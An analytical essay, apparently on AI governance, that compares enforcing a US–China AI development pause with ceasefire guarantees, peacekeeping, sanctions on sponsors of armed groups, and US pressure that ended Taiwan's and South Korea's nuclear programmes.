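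Peacekeepers who stand between two armies are usually too few and too lightly armed to stop an attack, but they can prevent accidental clashes by keeping nervous soldiers apart. A UN force did this on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel after the 1956 war. That border stayed mostly quiet, while clashes continued on Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan. In May 1967 President Nasser told the force to leave. It had no right to stay, so Egypt could end the arrangement whenever it liked, though not secretly. Israel took the expulsion as a sign that Egypt was about to attack, and attacked first.

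Promises to punish violations usually come from one powerful state. Payments usually do too, typically as aid that would stop if the recipient broke the agreement.

### Guarantees in civil wars

The strongest claim for outside guarantors comes from research on civil wars. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that rebels and governments often agree on terms but are afraid to carry them out. Unlike states, which keep their armies when they make peace, the two sides in a civil war have to merge theirs, and either could be destroyed in the process if the other cheated. An outsider that protects both sides while they merge makes it safer to disarm.

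Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. An outside state guaranteed the settlement in six of them, and all six settlements succeeded. Of the other 35 wars, only two ended in a successful settlement, in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an organised army to give up. The gap is smaller among the 17 wars in which the two sides held formal talks. Settlements succeeded in all six of those with a guarantee and in two of the 11 without one.

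That is still a large difference, but it depends on how Walter classified a few cases. A settlement counted as a success if it lasted five years, so Sudan's 1972 agreement qualifies even though war resumed in 1983. Lebanon's 1976 agreement qualifies too, although most historians date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. Vietnam counts as a war without a guarantee, even though Richard Nixon privately promised South Vietnam in 1973 that the United States would respond with full force if the North broke the Paris agreement. The United States didn't keep that promise, but Walter counts a promise alone as a guarantee only if a leader makes it publicly. The rule is sensible, but it excludes a promise that failed. Because the data contain no failed guarantees, Walter's regression didn't properly separate the effect of guarantees from other influences.

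Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), covers negotiations up to 1992. The two sides signed a bargain in 62% of cases, but never carried out almost half of those bargains. This suggests that carrying out an AI pause could be as hard as getting the United States and China to sign one.

According to Walter's 1997 article, a believable guarantor needs its own interest in keeping its promise, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show resolve in advance. It might station troops where an attack would hit them, or get its government's permission to use force before any breach occurs. An AI guarantor could similarly pass a law requiring its electricity regulator to cut power to a data centre once inspectors report a breach.

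How much of this applies to AI depends on what the parties give up. If they keep their chips, as they would under both MIRI's draft and Plan A, each could restart development after a breach, much as a state can call on its army after a ceasefire fails. A pause would then resemble a ceasefire between states, which often holds without a guarantor. It would become more like a civil-war settlement as the time to respond to a breach shrank, because restarting would be less likely to protect the party that had complied.

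### Peacekeepers and hard cases

Fortna studied 48 ceasefires between pairs of states from 1946 to 1997. The raw figures make peacekeeping look harmful, because war later resumed in more than half of the cases with monitors or peacekeepers (about 18 of 34, calculated from the totals) and in only a fifth of those without (about 3 of 14).

But outsiders don't choose ceasefires at random. If they go where peace is most fragile, their missions will fail often even if they help. If they go only where both sides already want peace, their missions will succeed often even if they do nothing. A made-up example shows how misleading the raw figures can be. Suppose there are 50 hard ceasefires and 50 easy ones, and peacekeepers go to 40 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones:

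| | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceasefires that fail | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Easy ceasefires that fail | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All ceasefires that fail | 21 of 50 (42%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Peacekeepers reduce failures in both groups, yet their overall record is worse.

Fortna found signs of this pattern in the real data. Peacekeepers were more likely to deploy after a war that ended in a draw, which tends to leave a fragile peace, and they never deployed after the three wars in which one side destroyed the other or replaced its government. Once Fortna controlled for the outcome of the war, the two states' history of conflict and several other factors, the risk that war would resume at any given time was more than 85% lower with peacekeepers than without. For example, if the risk without peacekeepers were a constant 10% a year, the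 chance of another war within ten years would be 65%. With an 85% lower risk, it would be 14%.

Unarmed monitors reduced the risk by 85% and armed peacekeepers by 90%, and mission size made no measurable difference. This suggests that peacekeepers help mainly by providing information and settling disputes, since a larger force should be better at physically stopping an army.

The result is encouraging but fragile, partly because 19 of the 48 ceasefires come from the Arab-Israeli conflict. Fortna could also control only for differences that show up in the data, which usually don't include a government's private wish for peace. A state that agrees to let in monitors may already have decided not to attack.

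Civil wars show a similar pattern. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) covers 115 civil wars since the Second World War. Fighting resumed in 42% of those without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them. The gap was wider among wars since the Cold War that nobody clearly won, where fighting resumed in 8 of 16 (50%) without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 (35%) with them. A later study by Fortna of 60 civil wars found that peacekeepers reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80%, according to Columbia Magazine's *Pay for Peace*.

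Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Fortna mentions one who reanalysed data that another team had used to show benefits from some kinds of peacekeeping, and who found no significant effect on how long peace lasted. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan 2017) reports that scholars still disagree about what makes peace last.

Researchers also disagree about whether the terms of an agreement affect how long peace lasts. In *Peace Time*, Fortna finds that states write stronger agreements after the wars most likely to recur, and that demilitarised zones, joint commissions and outside guarantees then make another war less likely. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, extended Fortna's data back to 1914 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect. Peace lasted longest after wars in which the winner replaced the loser's government. That is not a usable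 model for a pause between nuclear powers, and the disagreement is a reason not to expect too much from careful drafting.

### Ceasefires that outsiders force

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, find that ceasefires produced by outside pressure are significantly more likely to fail. They argue that a ceasefire lasts only while both sides expect no better terms from another war. If outsiders stop a war early, one side may remain convinced that it was about to win, and monitors and penalties often can't make up for that.

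The selection problem arises here too, because outsiders may put most pressure on the governments least willing to stop. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) tries to deal with it by comparing similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure, using ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires under diplomatic pressure broke down sooner, and those under military pressure lasted longer. Economic pressure had no long-run effect. Pechenkina's explanation is that mild pressure can push a government into terms it dislikes without making another war much worse for it, whereas severe pressure makes another war so much worse that even a dissatisfied government would rather negotiate.

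This evidence weakens the case for the middle-power agreement, which would use trade penalties to push the United States and China into a pause that neither had chosen. It suggests that economic pressure might get them to sign without making the pause any more durable. An embargo on chips could work better than most economic sanctions, because it limits what a violator can do later as well as making it poorer. But the two countries would still be submitting to a pause they didn't want.

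### Sinai since 1979

The peace between Egypt and Israel is the best example of all four kinds of help working together. The two countries fought four major wars between 1948 and 1973, and a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, but they have not gone to war since signing their treaty in March 1979.

The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel limits the troops and weapons each side may keep near the border. The Soviet Union opposed a UN force, so the United States, Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers, which began work in April 1982. Its observers count troops and equipment in each zone, and either country can ask for extra inspections. The treaty also bars either country from expelling the peacekeepers by itself, as Nasser had done in 1967.

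The United States also promised to consult both countries after a violation and to take whatever action it considered appropriate. It further assured Israel in writing that it might strengthen the US presence in the region or send emergency supplies. Egypt protested that the United States was treating it as the likely violator. China could make the same complaint about an AI pause whose guarantors were all American allies.

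Egypt has received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid since the late 1980s, and Israel receives $3.8 billion a year under its current agreement. Either government would risk losing this aid by starting a war with the other. But the United States has also used the aid for other purposes, suspending part of Egypt's in 2013 after a military coup and restoring it in 2015. Aid deters breaches less if the recipient might lose it for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

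It is hard to say how much the money matters. Egypt also got the Sinai back, which removed its main reason for fighting. Israel and Syria kept a ceasefire on the Golan Heights for decades, with UN peacekeepers between them, long after American economic aid to Syria had ended. Fortna notes that the Golan stayed quiet even in 1982, when the two countries' armies fought each other in Lebanon. Continuing payments may therefore help without being necessary.

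Israel and Egypt have also adapted the arrangement in the Sinai. When militants became a serious threat there after 2011, Israel agreed to let Egypt bring in more troops than the treaty allows. The parties to an AI pause would need a similar way to change their limits as algorithms improved, preferably with a clear record of what each had agreed to.

### The Syrian zones of 2017

In May 2017 Russia, Iran and Turkey declared themselves guarantors of four "de-escalation zones" in Syria, where fighting was supposed to stop for at least six months. Russia and Iran were already fighting for President Bashar al-Assad's government, while Turkey backed rebels and had troops in the north. Neither the government nor the rebels signed the agreement. It allowed attacks on jihadist groups, so anyone who wanted to bomb a zone could say that jihadists were there.

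By the end of July 2018, Assad's forces, with Russian air support, had retaken three of the four zones. The United States had helped arrange a ceasefire in the southern one, but when Assad's forces attacked, it told the rebels not to expect American military help. To punish the violations, Russia would have had to act against its own ally in the middle of a campaign that both were winning.

Only Idlib, in the northwest, where Turkey had stationed soldiers, remained outside Assad's control. The soldiers didn't prevent a major offensive in 2019 and 2020. But after an air strike killed more than 30 of them in February 2020, Turkey hit back hard and agreed a new ceasefire with Russia within days. The front then moved little until November 2024, when rebels from Idlib began the offensive that overthrew Assad. Turkey defended the zone because it wanted to keep rebel allies on its border and avoid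 another wave of refugees. These interests made it a credible protector of one side rather than a neutral guarantor.

### Lebanon and Gaza

The United States and France arranged the ceasefire that began on 27 November 2024 between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Israel was to leave southern Lebanon within 60 days, while the Lebanese army replaced Hezbollah's fighters there. An American general chaired a committee that dealt with complaints, and UN peacekeepers were already in place.

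The ceasefire ended the full-scale war but not the attacks. Israel kept five positions inside Lebanon and struck almost daily, saying that Hezbollah was rearming. By November 2025 the UN peacekeepers had recorded roughly 10,000 Israeli violations, most of them flights through Lebanese airspace, but nobody penalised Israel for them, and the only guarantor with much influence over Israel largely accepted its reasons. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Hezbollah fired on Israel and Israel began a new campaign in Lebanon. A new truce followed in April. The Security Council had decided in August 2025, at American and Israeli urging, to end the peacekeepers' mandate on 31 December 2026.

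The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 had more guarantors. The United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey signed a declaration supporting it, and between them they had influence over both Israel and Hamas. In the first exchange, Hamas released the 20 living hostages and Israel released nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees, all within days. Each side could see immediately whether the other had complied.

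The open-ended promises went less well. Hamas didn't disarm, and Israeli forces stayed in more than half of Gaza. After an attack on its soldiers in late October, Israel carried out strikes that killed more than 100 people in a day, according to Gaza's health ministry. Donald Trump defended the strikes and said the ceasefire was not in danger. By the end of 2025 the ministry had counted more than 400 deaths since the ceasefire began. The Security Council authorised an international force in November. In January 2026 the United States announced a second phase, but there was still no settled plan for disarming Hamas.

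| Ceasefire | Outside guarantors | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai, since 1979 | United States | Inspections, and aid to both sides | Aid also serves other purposes |
| Syrian zones, 2017 | Russia, Iran, Turkey | Turkish troops in Idlib | Guarantors were fighting in the war |
| Lebanon, 2024 | United States, France | Observers recorded violations | No penalty followed |
| Gaza, 2025 | United States, Egypt, Qatar, Turkey | Influence over both sides | No agreed path to disarmament |

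### What an AI pause could borrow

Observers would matter more in an AI pause than in most ceasefires, because a government may not know that its rival has started a forbidden training run, whereas soldiers know when they are being shot at. The observers would therefore have to detect breaches as well as say who was responsible. To avoid U Thant's dilemma, the agreement could assign negotiations to someone else and require the observers to publish certain findings within a fixed number of days.

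Payments may help sustain an AI pause even more than they help sustain ceasefires. Gan's model can be extended so that outsiders pay each country 0.5 for as long as the pause appears to hold, and stop when inspectors find a breach. The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout then falls from 32% to 26%, the same as with an expected penalty of 0.5. But the payment also raises the advantage of cooperating over racing from 1.5 to 2.0, so both countries would fund a third more monitoring. Together these effects reduce the critical window from 6.89 months to about 4.05. A penalty of 0.5 reduces it only to 5.40, and a penalty twice as large only to 4.44. These results assume that outsiders can afford the payments and that a violator keeps receiving them until it is caught.

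Nobody can support the United States or China the way the United States supports Egypt. The incentive would have to be something both wanted, such as medicines or scientific results from AI systems that inspectors had approved. Plan A offers other countries a share of computing power. Giving chips to the two leading powers would be a mistake, because larger chip stocks shorten the response window. Access to computers in monitored data centres would be safer, since the hosts could withdraw it.

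The Sinai also shows why a guarantor should have a stake in its relations with both sides. The United States wanted good relations with Egypt and Israel and supplied weapons to both, so each had reason to listen to it. The Netherlands, South Korea and some Gulf states have important business with both the United States and China. But most of them depend on American protection, and they have much less influence over the United States than it had over Egypt.

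The exchange of hostages and prisoners in Gaza suggests dividing a pause into steps that each side can check before taking the next. The United States and China might each declare one group of data centres and admit the other's inspectors before moving on to the next group. But this can't reassure either government about hidden sites.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Peacekeepers in the Golan could stand in a strip of land between two armies, but an AI pause has no such buffer zone. The forbidden activity could happen in any building with enough chips and electricity, perhaps in a country that neither party suspects. Inspectors inside known data centres are the nearest equivalent to a buffer force, and a violator could avoid them by working at an undeclared site.

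Ceasefires can also survive many violations. Fortna counts a ceasefire as having failed only when full-scale war resumes, which excludes the 1987 fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia that killed about 300 people. By that standard, Lebanon's ceasefire survived its first year despite thousands of violations. A pause might also survive small breaches, such as a training run slightly over the limit. But if one breakout produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, a new agreement with new monitors could not repair the failure. An 85% reduction in the risk of another war is therefore a poor guide to how safe a monitored pause would be.

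Soldiers and voters get tired of war, which can make peace easier to keep over time. Breaking out of an AI pause, however, becomes more tempting as chip stocks grow, so monitoring and payments that are sufficient in the first year may be too weak in the third.

Stopping a conflict also doesn't settle it. Greig and Diehl, who studied long-running rivalries and civil wars, find that peacekeeping can discourage diplomacy and make a settlement less likely, especially between states. Leaders have less reason to make painful concessions once the fighting stops. Fortna offers the Sinai as a counterexample, since UN peacekeepers kept the front quiet there while Egypt and Israel negotiated their treaty. The parties to an AI pause could likewise use the time to make AI safer and agree on how to share control of it, or they could use it to prepare to race. If outsiders had forced them to stop and nothing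 else had changed, they would have many more chips when the pressure ended and the same reasons to race.

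## How enforcing an AI pause differs from restraining an armed group through its sponsor

Governments that can't stop an armed group directly often put pressure on its sponsor, the state that supplies it with money, weapons, territory or training. Cutting off an AI developer's chips would target something it depends on too, but the developer would keep the chips it already had, whereas an armed group has to replace the ammunition it uses. A chip supplier also usually has no say in what its customers do. The American campaign to stop Taiwan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons is a closer match for enforcing an AI pause, at least in countries that rely on another state for protection.

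### What a sponsor gains and gives up

*The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) treats sponsorship as a kind of hiring. A state that wants to weaken a rival can pay rebels to fight instead of sending its own army. The state loses fewer soldiers, benefits from the rebels' local knowledge, and can deny being involved. Of 285 rebel groups active since 1945 in a dataset that Salehyan helped compile, 134 (47%) had a clear foreign backer, and another 30 allegedly had one. In 20 cases the foreign government also sent troops to fight beside the rebels.

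Karlén's *Historical trends in external support in civil wars* reports that outside states supported the rebels or the government in about two thirds of internal armed conflicts between 1975 and 2009. Foreign weapons, the most common form of support, reached at least one side in 54% of the years of conflict, and foreign training did in 50%.

The sponsor gives up some control in return for these savings. It can't be sure beforehand that the rebels it chooses are competent or loyal, and afterwards it knows less than they do about their actions. They may keep the money for themselves, massacre civilians or turn on the sponsor. Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila's rebels overthrow the government of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Kabila then expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies.

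Sponsors try to keep control of rebels by choosing groups that share their aims, placing advisers among them, and threatening to stop supplies. The threat matters a great deal because no court will enforce the bargain. Salehyan points out that a sponsor may deliberately give rebels enough to survive but not enough to win, because a group that no longer needs its sponsor has no reason to obey it. A group with several sponsors is also harder to control. UNITA, an Angolan rebel group, received help from the United States, South Africa and other African states, so it could withstand the loss of one sponsor.

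Outsiders who want to end a war can try to use the sponsor's influence, but the sponsor may not want peace. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) estimated how the goals of outside states affected the chance of a civil war ending at any given time, using wars since the Second World War. Wars lasted substantially longer when an outside state had aims separate from those of the people fighting. Such a state is one more party that has to accept a settlement. It also suffers less from the fighting than the local combatants do and expects to gain less from a deal, so it has less reason to compromise.

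*The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed, 2017) finds that a war is less likely to end when outsiders supply money and guns than when they give other kinds of help. Rebels can use money and guns for many purposes, which makes it hard for their opponents to judge how strong they have become. Chips also have many uses, so a supplier that sells them for weather forecasting or medical research can't tell from the sale alone whether the buyer will use them to train a forbidden model.

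### Why pressure on sponsors often fails

Threats and sanctions from other states have rarely persuaded sponsors to stop. *Turning off the Taps* (Karlén, 2019) studied how long states kept supporting rebels between 1975 and 2009, and found outside pressure "largely ineffective". Support was more likely to end if the sponsoring government and the rebels had no ethnic ties, and many sponsors withdrew as the Cold War ended. Both findings suggest sponsors stop when they no longer care much about the rebels or the rivalry behind the war.

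This may understate the effect of pressure, since governments that fear sanctions may never become sponsors. Miller made a similar argument about nuclear programmes. But fear of sanctions does little to stop a government that has already decided to break a pause.

Failure doesn't necessarily make a sponsor give up either. *Sponsors of War*, a dissertation on state support for rebels, examines American decisions about Nicaragua in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s. Officials tended to increase support when they blamed setbacks on other countries, and often reduced it when they blamed their own policy. Sanctions on an AI violator could give its leaders a foreign enemy to blame for the project's difficulties.

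An armed group can also survive the end of its sponsor's support. Karlén (2017), in *The legacy of foreign patrons*, finds that wars in which rebels had foreign support are more likely to resume in the short term, because the rebels get help again or expect to. Support that lasted for years raised this risk more than support from several states at once. A government that had long backed a forbidden AI project would likewise leave behind trained staff, tested code and supply routes that would make the project easier to restart.

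### Liberia and the RUF

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) invaded Sierra Leone from Liberia in 1991. Karlén notes that the RUF trained in Libya and received supplies from Liberia. Its main backer, Charles Taylor, led his own rebellion in Liberia and became president there in 1997. The RUF controlled rich diamond fields and exported many of the stones through Liberia. In December 2000, UN investigators reported that Taylor's government was supplying weapons in return, and estimated the RUF's diamond income at $25 million to $125 million a year.

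The UN Security Council decided to put pressure on the sponsor. On 7 March 2001 it imposed a new arms embargo on Liberia and gave Taylor two months to stop supporting the RUF and expel its members. If he didn't, the Council would ban Liberian diamond exports and stop senior officials from travelling. Taylor said he had complied, but the Council wasn't convinced, and both bans took effect on 7 May. The RUF began large-scale disarmament later that month. The war officially ended in January 2002.

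The RUF was also in serious trouble on the battlefield, so the timing makes the sanctions look more effective than they may have been. British troops had intervened in Sierra Leone in May 2000, and the country's government had captured the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh. Early in 2001, Guinea's army inflicted heavy losses on RUF fighters who had attacked Guinea from Sierra Leone and Liberia. The UN was expanding its peacekeeping force to 17,500 troops. Taylor also faced a rebellion in Liberia, so he needed weapons and fighters himself.

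The sanctions probably helped by making it harder for the RUF to sell diamonds and replace its losses. But Taylor remained an unreliable partner, and UN investigators found that he kept importing weapons despite the embargo. In 2012 an international court convicted him of aiding the RUF's crimes. The judges found that he had substantial influence over the group but did not command it, so even a sincere order from him might not have ended the war.

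For an AI pause, the most useful part of this case is the two-month warning, which specified exactly what Taylor had to do and what would happen if he refused. But the Council issued it ten years after the war began. In Gan's model, only 5.7 months are available for a response once a pause has lasted two years, and a two-month warning would use up more than a third of that time.

### Rwanda and the M23

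In 2012 mutineers from the Congolese army formed the M23, and that November they captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo. UN investigators reported that Rwanda was arming and directing them, which Rwanda denied. The United States, Britain, Germany and several other donors suspended or delayed aid to Rwanda, where foreign aid paid for about 40% of the budget. The M23 left Goma after 11 days under pressure from neighbouring states, but it kept fighting nearby.

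The response combined pressure on Rwanda with military force. The Security Council created a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers with orders to attack armed groups, and in October 2013 the brigade supported a Congolese offensive against the M23. American and British officials urged Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, not to intervene. Rwanda largely stayed out, and the M23 gave up on 5 November. Either the pressure or the offensive might have failed alone, because the M23 had survived months of aid cuts to Rwanda, and Rwandan help could have rescued it from the offensive.

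The M23 returned in late 2021, after eight years. That gap is rather long for Karlén's finding about short-term recurrence to explain, but much of the old support structure had survived. Hundreds of fighters had fled to Rwanda and Uganda, and Rwanda still wanted influence in eastern Congo. The group took Goma again in January 2025 and Bukavu the next month. By then foreign aid made up a smaller part of Rwanda's budget, which gave Western governments less influence over Kagame. They also had more to lose by confronting him, because they had come to value Rwandan troops in other African conflicts.

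The presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in December 2025. The M23 captured another city, Uvira, later that month, but withdrew in January under international pressure. The United States then targeted Rwanda directly. It sanctioned the Rwandan army and four commanders in March 2026, and a gold refinery and three mining companies in June, according to Kahawatungu's *US sanctions Rwanda's defence ministry over DR Congo conflict*. In October it added the defence ministry and Zigama, a financial institution that serves the security forces. According to Human Rights Watch's *New US Sanctions Target Rwanda’s Abusive Role in Eastern Congo* (2026), these sanctions effectively bar both from using the dollar in international transactions.

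Nine days after the United States announced those sanctions, the M23 and its allies began an offensive. They advanced about 50 kilometres, according to AFP's *DR Congo armed rebellion advances in eastern offensive* (2026). By early December they had also taken Luvungi, a town on the way to Uvira, AP's *Rebel leader Kabila accuses Congo of attacks on rebels following clashes* reports. This is weak evidence that the sanctions failed, because financial sanctions take time to work and the rebels may have planned the offensive earlier. But it shows that sanctions on a sponsor may do little to stop an operation already under way.

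The M23 has also become less dependent on gifts. It holds mines, including Rubaya, a major source of the metal ore coltan. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that it earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing Rubaya's output. *Death Was Everywhere* (de Montjoye, 2026) documents large-scale roundups and forced recruitment. Since October 2026 the M23 has belonged to a coalition led by Congo's former president Joseph Kabila, the son of Laurent. Rwanda still provides support that these sources can't easily replace. The US Treasury accuses it of sending thousands of troops, surface-to-air missiles and jamming equipment (Newsroom America, *US Sanctions Rwandan Defence Ministry and Bank Over M23 Support*, 2026).

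Rwanda, the sponsor, also benefits, and *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes coltan as its de facto reward. Rwanda's government says its concern is security, because Congo hasn't neutralised the FDLR, a militia linked to the 1994 genocide, as the Washington agreement requires. A government accused of breaking an AI pause could likewise defend itself by pointing to an unsettled complaint against its rival. Outsiders would then have to judge both accusations before they knew whom to penalise.

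### Comparing rebels with AI developers

The table compares an armed group with two kinds of developer, one that buys chips from a foreign company and one that has its own government's support. The entries about AI are inferences.

| | Armed group and its sponsor | Developer and foreign chip supplier | Developer and its own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Weapons, money, training, territory | Chips, parts, repairs | Permits, electricity, money, protection from foreign pressure |
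| Can it find another source? | Often, from other states, mines or smugglers | Hardly, for advanced chips in large numbers | Only by moving abroad |
| Can it live on stocks? | For weeks or months of heavy fighting | For years | Not for electricity, beyond what its generators can provide |
| How visible is the tie? | Often secret | Sales leave records, but smuggling doesn't | Usually public, except for secret projects |
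| Can the supplier deny it? | Fairly easily | It can blame a dishonest reseller | Not easily, if the site is large |
| What does the supplier want? | A weaker rival, security, minerals | Profit | Economic growth, military advantage |
| What happens if support stops? | The group weakens, bargains or finds a new sponsor | Installed chips keep running | Computation stops, but copies of the model may survive |

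The most important difference between rebels and an AI developer buying chips is that rebels use up their supplies. A rebel force that has 30 tonnes of ammunition and fires 10 tonnes a month has to find more within three months or fight less, so cutting off supplies from its sponsor can weaken an attack already under way. Training a model doesn't use up a developer's chips, so cutting off new ones mainly affects its next project.

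Enforcers of an AI pause benefit from the shortage of alternative suppliers. UNITA could turn to several governments, and almost any state can provide rifles. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment for them, so a developer can't easily play one supplier against another. But an intermediary can still pass chips on. Karlén and Rauta's *Dealers and Brokers in Civil Wars* describes how powerful states send support to rebels through a third state, which may have aims of its own. The United States armed Afghan rebels through Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistani intelligence decided which groups got the weapons. A chip supplier has even less control over a reseller that wants to evade the rules, and would need to cut off suspicious intermediaries as well as the violator.

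A chip company also has a simpler motive than a sponsor. Nvidia wants sales and doesn't need a particular buyer to win a war. Its home government can order it to stop selling, and in principle someone could compensate it for the lost sales. Compensating Rwanda for giving up influence over territory on its border would be harder. But a supplier can only stop selling. It doesn't direct the buyer's work, so it has no officers inside the project and can't order the project to end.

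A government has much more power over a developer on its territory than a sponsor has over an armed group. It can arrest anyone who refuses to stop. Taylor could plausibly say that he didn't command the RUF, but a government that wants a large data centre closed can close it. Outsiders should therefore be less willing to accept "we can't control them" as an excuse, except perhaps for a small hidden cluster. Like a sponsor, the government still knows less than the people doing the work. It can learn more through regular inspections and whistleblowers, much as sponsors rely on their own advisers and on complaints from civilians.

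A government's power to stop its own AI developer helps only if the government wants to use it. If outsiders have a 50% chance of persuading a sponsor to stop supporting an armed group, and losing that support has a 50% chance of stopping the group, their overall chance of success is 25%. If a government can always stop its own developer, and outsiders have the same 50% chance of persuading it to do so, their overall chance rises to 50%. But if the government itself ordered the developer to break the pause, and outsiders have only a 10% chance of changing its mind, their overall chance is 10%.

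These made-up figures separate two situations that a statement such as "an American company broke the pause" could describe. If the company is deceiving its government, outsiders may only need to show officials the evidence. If the government is behind the project, outsiders have no separate sponsor to pressure and would have to coerce a great power.

### Taiwan and South Korea

The United States has twice stopped a protected ally's nuclear weapons programme. These cases are closer to an AI pause than those of the RUF or the M23, because each violator was a capable state that set its own aims but needed foreign technology.

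South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States had just withdrawn about 20,000 troops, a third of its force there, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which it could have used to extract plutonium for bombs from spent reactor fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, American officials looked more closely at such purchases and worked out what Park was doing. They warned South Korea that it could lose American help with nuclear power and, eventually, American military protection. They also put pressure on France, and on Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

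Stopping the purchase didn't end South Korea's interest in a bomb. When Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops, some South Korean politicians again called for one. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. In 2004 South Korea admitted that, without telling inspectors, its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

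Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada and worked on extracting plutonium from the fuel. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing, and the United States demanded further restrictions the next year, but some work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA for years, left for the United States. Washington then insisted that Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle a new facility for handling plutonium, and Taiwan complied within months.

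American pressure worked partly because the United States supplied several things that were hard to replace at once. It provided Taiwan with weapons, and with enriched uranium for power stations that produced about half of Taiwan's electricity in the mid-1980s. It also had some 40,000 troops in South Korea. Neither country had yet built a bomb to replace this protection. If either had lost American protection before finishing one, its neighbours would have had both a reason and an opportunity to attack.

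The Americans could also see much of what was happening through close contacts with both governments and, in Taiwan, an informant near the top of the programme. Miller found that sanctions rarely stop a nuclear programme once it is under way, and these exceptions depended on catching the work early. South Korea cancelled the French plant before it was built.

American protection reduced each ally's need for nuclear weapons and gave it a reason to fear losing that protection. The threat to withdraw it was awkward to carry out, because an abandoned ally would have needed nuclear weapons more than ever. The United States had to convince its allies that it would leave if they continued their weapons programs and stay if they stopped. Carter's withdrawal plan made the promise to stay less believable.

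The United States might use the same approach against an ally that hosted a forbidden AI project. A country such as Japan, Britain or the United Arab Emirates would have a lot to lose, and American officials would probably have good sources inside its government. But the United States, which made Taiwan close its reactor, could also use this kind of leverage to press Taiwan to keep supplying chips during an American breakout.

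Neither the United States nor China has a protector that could threaten to withdraw its support. Outsiders can refuse to sell them technology, but similar refusals did not stop China or Britain from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave China extensive help with its nuclear programme and promised it a sample bomb, but in June 1959 it refused to deliver the bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China tested its own bomb in October 1964. The United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

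China tested a bomb a little over five years after the Soviet refusal, and Britain did so about six years after cooperation ended. Both periods are longer than the 36-month pause in Gan's model, although nobody knows how much sooner the two countries would have succeeded with help. An AI violator would be further along when it was cut off. In 1959 China still had to finish a uranium enrichment plant, while the United States and China already have large data centres and people who know how to train frontier models.

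The security guarantee in the American offer would be just as hard to reproduce. Taiwan and South Korea could give up their nuclear weapons programmes because the United States promised to defend them against neighbours they feared. No outsider can promise to defend the United States or China against a rival's superintelligence. Each would need convincing evidence that the other had stopped too, so inspections would have to provide the reassurance that American troops gave South Korea.

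## Whether the enforcers would act, and on whose behalf

American pressure on Taiwan and South Korea worked because both believed the United States would carry out its threats. The Netherlands, Taiwan and other possible enforcers of an AI pause also have plenty to withhold, but withholding it would cost them sales, invite retaliation and perhaps lose them an ally. A violator might therefore reasonably bet that they wouldn't act.

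### What an enforcer weighs

An outside enforcer has reason to act if

d × H + G + M > L + K + A

H is the harm a successful breakout would do to the enforcer, and d is how much the enforcer's action lowers the chance of one. G is the value of a reputation for keeping promises, and M is any payment for acting. The downsides of acting are lost sales (L), retaliation (K) and damage to alliances (A).

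According to IO+, ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025, 33% of it (about €10.8 billion) from China. Suppose the Dutch government thought a Chinese breakout would cost the Netherlands a year's GDP, or roughly €1.1 trillion. Giving up a year of ASML's Chinese sales would then be worthwhile if it made the breakout one percentage point less likely to succeed. This overstates the cost, because it counts ASML's lost revenue rather than its lost profit.

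Lost sales should therefore deter only a government that doubts the danger or doubts that its own action would help. The Dutch government could reasonably doubt that its action would help, because refusing to service chipmaking machines takes a year or more to reduce a factory's output. In a breakout that lasts six months, d could be close to zero.

### Six possible enforcers

The table compares what six possible enforcers have at stake with each great power.

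| Enforcer | At stake with China | At stake with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A third of ASML's 2025 revenue | American parts for ASML's machines, NATO protection |
| Taiwan | Less than a tenth of TSMC's 2025 revenue, and the risk of invasion | About three quarters of TSMC's 2025 revenue, and most of Taiwan's imported weapons |
| South Korea | Large Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China | About 28,500 American troops |
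| Japan | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | More than 50,000 American troops |
| United Arab Emirates | Its largest trading partner | Chip licences and help with air defence |
| Microsoft | Very little revenue | Its home government, and a large stake in OpenAI |

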